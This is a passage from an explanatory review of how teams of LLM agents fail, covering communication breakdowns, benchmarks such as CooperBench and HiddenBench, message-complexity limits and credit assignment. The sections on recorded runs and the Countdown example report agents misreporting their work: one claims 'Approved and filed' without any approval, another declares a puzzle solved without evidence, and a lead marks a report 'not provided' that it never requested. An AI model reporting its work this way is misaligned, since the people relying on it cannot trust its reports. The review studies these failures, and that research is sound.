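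The argument is less convincing for the components that support the roles. Separate contexts, a message channel and a score that agents can check contain little knowledge about any particular task, and they don't dictate how agents divide the work. In the experiments with nested expressions, the models gained the benefits of isolation only after people imposed it. Sutton would presumably accept some of these components as general methods that let a system use more computation. Park's rule that agents must choose different approaches is harder to classify. A trained team might learn to do this, or it might keep repeating one approach, as the maze explorers without demonstrations kept taking the first door.

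The bitter-lesson argument is probably right about job titles and fixed speaking orders, at least for models that already reason well and tasks that don't require a formal record. There is much less evidence that trained teams outperform hand-designed ones. Moonshot's comparison of the Kimi K2.5 swarm with a single agent did not include a hand-designed team or equalise token use. A direct test would compare the same model, with the same token budget, in three forms: alone, in the best team people can design, and as an orchestrator trained to delegate only when it helps.

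## Where communication between separate agents breaks down

Every team of separate agents, trained or designed by hand, depends on messages, and any message can leave out information that the recipient needs. Suppose an orchestrator asks two sub-agents to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 in a Countdown puzzle, but omits the rule that each number must appear exactly once. The first sub-agent guesses that it may leave numbers out, finds 25 + 3 + 4 and reports "solved" without giving the sum. The second guesses the rule correctly, but miscalculates 5 + 3 as 9 and reports that it found no solution. The orchestrator accepts the first report and tells the user that the puzzle is solved. It could have noticed the missing 30 if the first sub-agent had included the sum in its report.

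### The same errors in recorded runs

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) describes counterparts to all of these errors in more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents worked for different people or companies, held private documents and could reach one another only through messages. In some scenarios their interests also conflicted, so the setting is harsher than one in which an orchestrator works with its own sub-agents.

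Agents that passed on a subtask sometimes dropped or changed limits such as a price ceiling or a required approval. When a request relied on a file the recipient didn't have, some recipients pointed this out, but others answered from assumptions without mentioning the missing file. One specialist reported a contract as "Approved and filed" although its lead found no record of the approval. Lead agents also submitted final documents before replies had arrived, and did so more often in larger teams. One lead listed an expert's report as "not provided" without ever having contacted the agent that had it.

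Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. Isolation probably explains part of this, because an agent often can't open the documents another agent describes, though it could still ask for the relevant passage. Noticing a contradiction did not always help either. An escrow agent recorded conflicting tracking numbers, then held the money indefinitely instead of refunding it. The researchers make claims only about which failures occur, not how often.

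### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known source on how often each kind of failure occurs is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an older study of teams whose members share a goal. It collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building such teams. Experts first read 150 traces without a fixed list of failures and grouped what they saw. They then refined the definitions until independent annotators agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers checked a language model against human labels, then used it to label traces on a larger scale. The percentages are shares of all recorded failures.

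| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a step (16%), not knowing when to stop (12%), disobeying the task specification (12%), losing the conversation history (3%), disobeying the role specification (2%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for clarification (7%), restarting the conversation (2%), ignoring another agent's input (2%), withholding information (1%) |
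| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9%), checking too little or not at all (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

Several of the most common failures, such as repeating a step, could also happen to a single agent. The two that concern messages most directly, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together make up less than 3% of failures. That is probably due more to the tasks than to the agents' skill, because withholding a fact can hardly cause a failure when every agent already has it.

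Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates the staff of a software company. Clearer role prompts raised its success on a small set of programming tasks from 25% to about 34%. Letting the agents repeat their reviews until the "chief technology officer" agent approved raised it to about 41%, but the team still failed most tasks. The models in these traces date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current rates.

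### Two programmers, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse agents do in pairs than alone. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add one feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. The agents work on separate copies and can communicate only by text message. They succeed if their changes merge and pass both features' tests. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent writing both features.

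The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which made merge conflicts rarer but did not significantly raise the success rate. Two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and never discuss what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failures closely. In 42% of them, the main cause was that one agent ignored work its partner had clearly announced. In another 32% it was broken or uncheckable promises, and in 26% it was a breakdown in conversation, such as unanswered questions.

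Some successful pairs divided up roles or files without being prompted, and both agents typically confirmed the split. So models could already organise themselves this way in January 2026, but only rarely.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each added agent brought another feature to get right. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each, and four would all work about 47% of the time. The observed 30% is well below that.

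The project's follow-up report, CooperBench (2026), repeated the test in May with GPT-5.5.

| Arrangement | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Pairs were now only five points behind a single agent. The stronger model may not be the only reason, because the agents could also fetch each other's code through Git, the standard tool for sharing code. But this sharing also caused a new failure in 32% of pairs, where both agents ended up with identical changes after copying from each other, and one of the two features was lost.

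The lead-and-member team did better because one agent was responsible for combining the features. The lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member finished. The report has no token counts, so extra work may explain some of the team's advantage over a single agent. But the shared notes clearly mattered too, since removing them in a smaller test cut successes from 31 of 50 tasks to 15 of 46. In 87% of the full team's failures, no tests could run on the merged program, so the main difficulty by then was combining the features rather than writing them.

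### Facts that nobody mentions

The CooperBench agents at least know that their partner is working on something else. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studies agents that aren't told that their information differs. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks modelled on "hidden profile" experiments in social psychology.

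In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people: West City, across a bridge; East Town, through a tunnel; or North Hill. All four know that the first two places are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
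- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. But neither agent has an obvious reason to mention its half of the problem, because each fact looks almost harmless on its own. A high river matters much more to someone who knows about the dam.

Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups discussed shared information much more than unique information.

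Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks to test whether the agents failed at sharing facts or at combining them.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Exchange facts first, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them. In the last condition, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong before the agents voted. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, with 46.7% accuracy on three tasks. Larger groups generally did worse. Accuracy fell from 51.4% with three agents to 2.3% with seven, but the first figure comes from only seven tasks and the second from five.

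### Averaging away the expert

A team of agents can fail to use an expert's knowledge even after the expert has shared it with everyone. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about the items, and the prompt identified that agent to the others as the expert. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was still 82% higher than the expert's own. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, but another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors.

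The same habit limited the damage when the researchers planted a saboteur, so deferring more readily would make a team more vulnerable to sabotage. These tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are old, small models. The team also chose its answer by majority vote, so an expert's answer could win only if others adopted it.

The paper's evidence that newer models hold their experts back is much weaker than its title suggests. Its headline figure for more capable models, a loss of up to 41.1%, compares the team with an ideal that picks a member with the right answer to each question, if there is one. Compared with its best single member, the team did about as well on four of the five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28% and its best member 29%. When the prompt named the most expert member for each question, the team scored 36%, more than any member alone, but that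 hint was based on who had answered correctly, which a real team wouldn't know.

### How many messages a task needs

Some communication overhead remains however capable the agents are. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* for w agents that split an input of N items equally. Waiting time is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and the entries omit constant factors.

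| Task | Waiting time | Messages | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: look up one item | Constant | Constant | w |
| State tracking: follow a state through N changes | N/w + log w | w | N |
| k-hop reasoning: follow a chain of k facts | k | k | At most w × k |

The simplest case of state tracking is parity, where the answer is 1 if a string has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. For example, four agents can split 11100100 into 11, 10, 01 and 00, which have parities 0, 1, 1 and 0. Agent 1 sends its 0 to agent 2, which combines it with its 1 to get 1. At the same time, agent 3 sends its 1 to agent 4, which combines it with its 0 and also gets 1. Agent 2 then sends its result to agent 4, which combines the two 1s to get 0. This is correct because the string has four 1s, and it took three messages.

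With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, the same method has a waiting time of about

$$\frac{1024}{32} + \log_2 32 = 37$$

steps instead of 1,024, and it needs 31 messages. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the number of messages must grow in proportion to the number of agents. If the bits are random and one agent's result goes missing, the other results say nothing about the answer.

Extra agents bring no such speedup for k-hop reasoning. Suppose the question is who b's boss's friend is. One agent has the fact that b's boss is a, and another has the fact that a's friend is c. No agent can look up a's friend until the first answer arrives. A chain of k facts can take about k rounds of messages, whether there are two agents or 200. Splitting the input still helps if it is too long for one context.

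Voting can't replace these messages. If each agent reads the whole string of length N, reasons for only about log N steps and then votes, the number of agents needed to compute parity by majority grows exponentially with some power of N. A single agent can do any team's work in the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor, so a team saves time and context rather than total work.

The proofs use an idealised form of attention. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, waiting time and communication followed the predicted trends, but the researchers had programmed the order of messages. On the shortest chains, which had four facts, voting sometimes beat the message protocol, probably because each round of messages is another chance to make a mistake.

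### What training could remove

Training seems well suited to reducing silence and repeated work, because both lower a team's reward and an agent can avoid them by acting differently. Jha and colleagues' agents learned to broadcast their private numbers under a team reward, and this is essentially the only thing the HiddenBench agents failed to do. Training could also teach a sub-agent to include its evidence in a report, or to ask about an ambiguous brief, if guessing often fails on the training tasks. Whether agents would learn to check one another's claims probably depends on how often those claims are false in training.

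Training can't reduce the number of rounds a k-hop question requires, and it can't teach a sub-agent to predict everything its parent will later need. Sharing everything works in HiddenBench because each agent has only a few short facts. If ten sub-agents each read 100,000 tokens, sharing everything would put a million tokens in every context and defeat the purpose of splitting up the work. The agents have to choose what to pass on without knowing what the others know. Training can improve that choice, but some of the omitted details will turn out to matter.

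Sending more messages doesn't solve the problem either. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that agents sent about 5,900 messages in the Minecraft trial that produced the sole fertilizer operator. The researchers had appointed no leader, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, but 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to Ada, the first name in the directory. Agents soon began asking Ada for permission before acting. When Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent and a third agent ate it, the colony banned throwing food, and agents warned against it in 85 later messages. This was one run with one model, so it can't establish how such groups usually behave.

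### Which message earned the reward

Training has to identify useful messages before it can encourage them, which is the problem of credit assignment. In the Countdown example at the start of this section, either a complete brief or a report that included the sum would probably have prevented the failure, so neither omission is the sole cause. The final score may also be a poor measure of what most of the agents contributed. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the lead agent, scores changed significantly, but replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. A reward based on such scores would provide very little signal for training the specialists.

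The simplest method gives every agent the team's reward. Zhang uses the term "credit diffusion" for what happens to the signal under such uniform credit. Suppose the reward is the sum of n independent contributions that vary equally. The correlation between one agent's contribution and the reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 0.5 for four agents and 0.1 for a hundred. Training would need roughly 25 times as many runs to get an equally clear signal about each agent in the larger team.

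A more precise method estimates what would have happened without a particular message m:

$$\text{credit}(m) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid m \text{ sent}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid m \text{ removed}]$$

To estimate the second term, researchers would rerun the episode from that point several times, since the other agents may react differently each time. At eight reruns per message, an episode with 30 messages would require 240 reruns.

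Crediting each message with the reward lost when it is removed can mislead, even when that loss is measured exactly. If a decision needs four facts from four agents, removing any one message makes the team fail, so each message gets a credit of 1, although the team's total reward is only 1. If two agents send the same essential fact, removing either message changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each message's contribution over every order in which the messages could be added. It gives a quarter to each of the four messages in the first case and half to each of the two in the second. But calculating it exactly requires the result for every subset of messages, which means 16 subsets for four messages and more than a million for 20.

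Researchers have done little work on assigning rewards or credit to individual messages. Of the 84 papers and systems in Zhang's survey, 23 assign them to whole agents and two to messages. Only one of those two, a method called C3, explicitly estimates what would have happened without a given message.

Developers face much the same problem when trying to find out why a team of agents failed. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several methods for locating the responsible agent and step. One, AgenTracer, trains an 8-billion-parameter model on traces labelled by replaying altered runs and by planting faults. Planted faults are useful for training because their locations are known, but natural faults may be harder to find. Tsui's models corrected planted errors far more often than errors they had made themselves.
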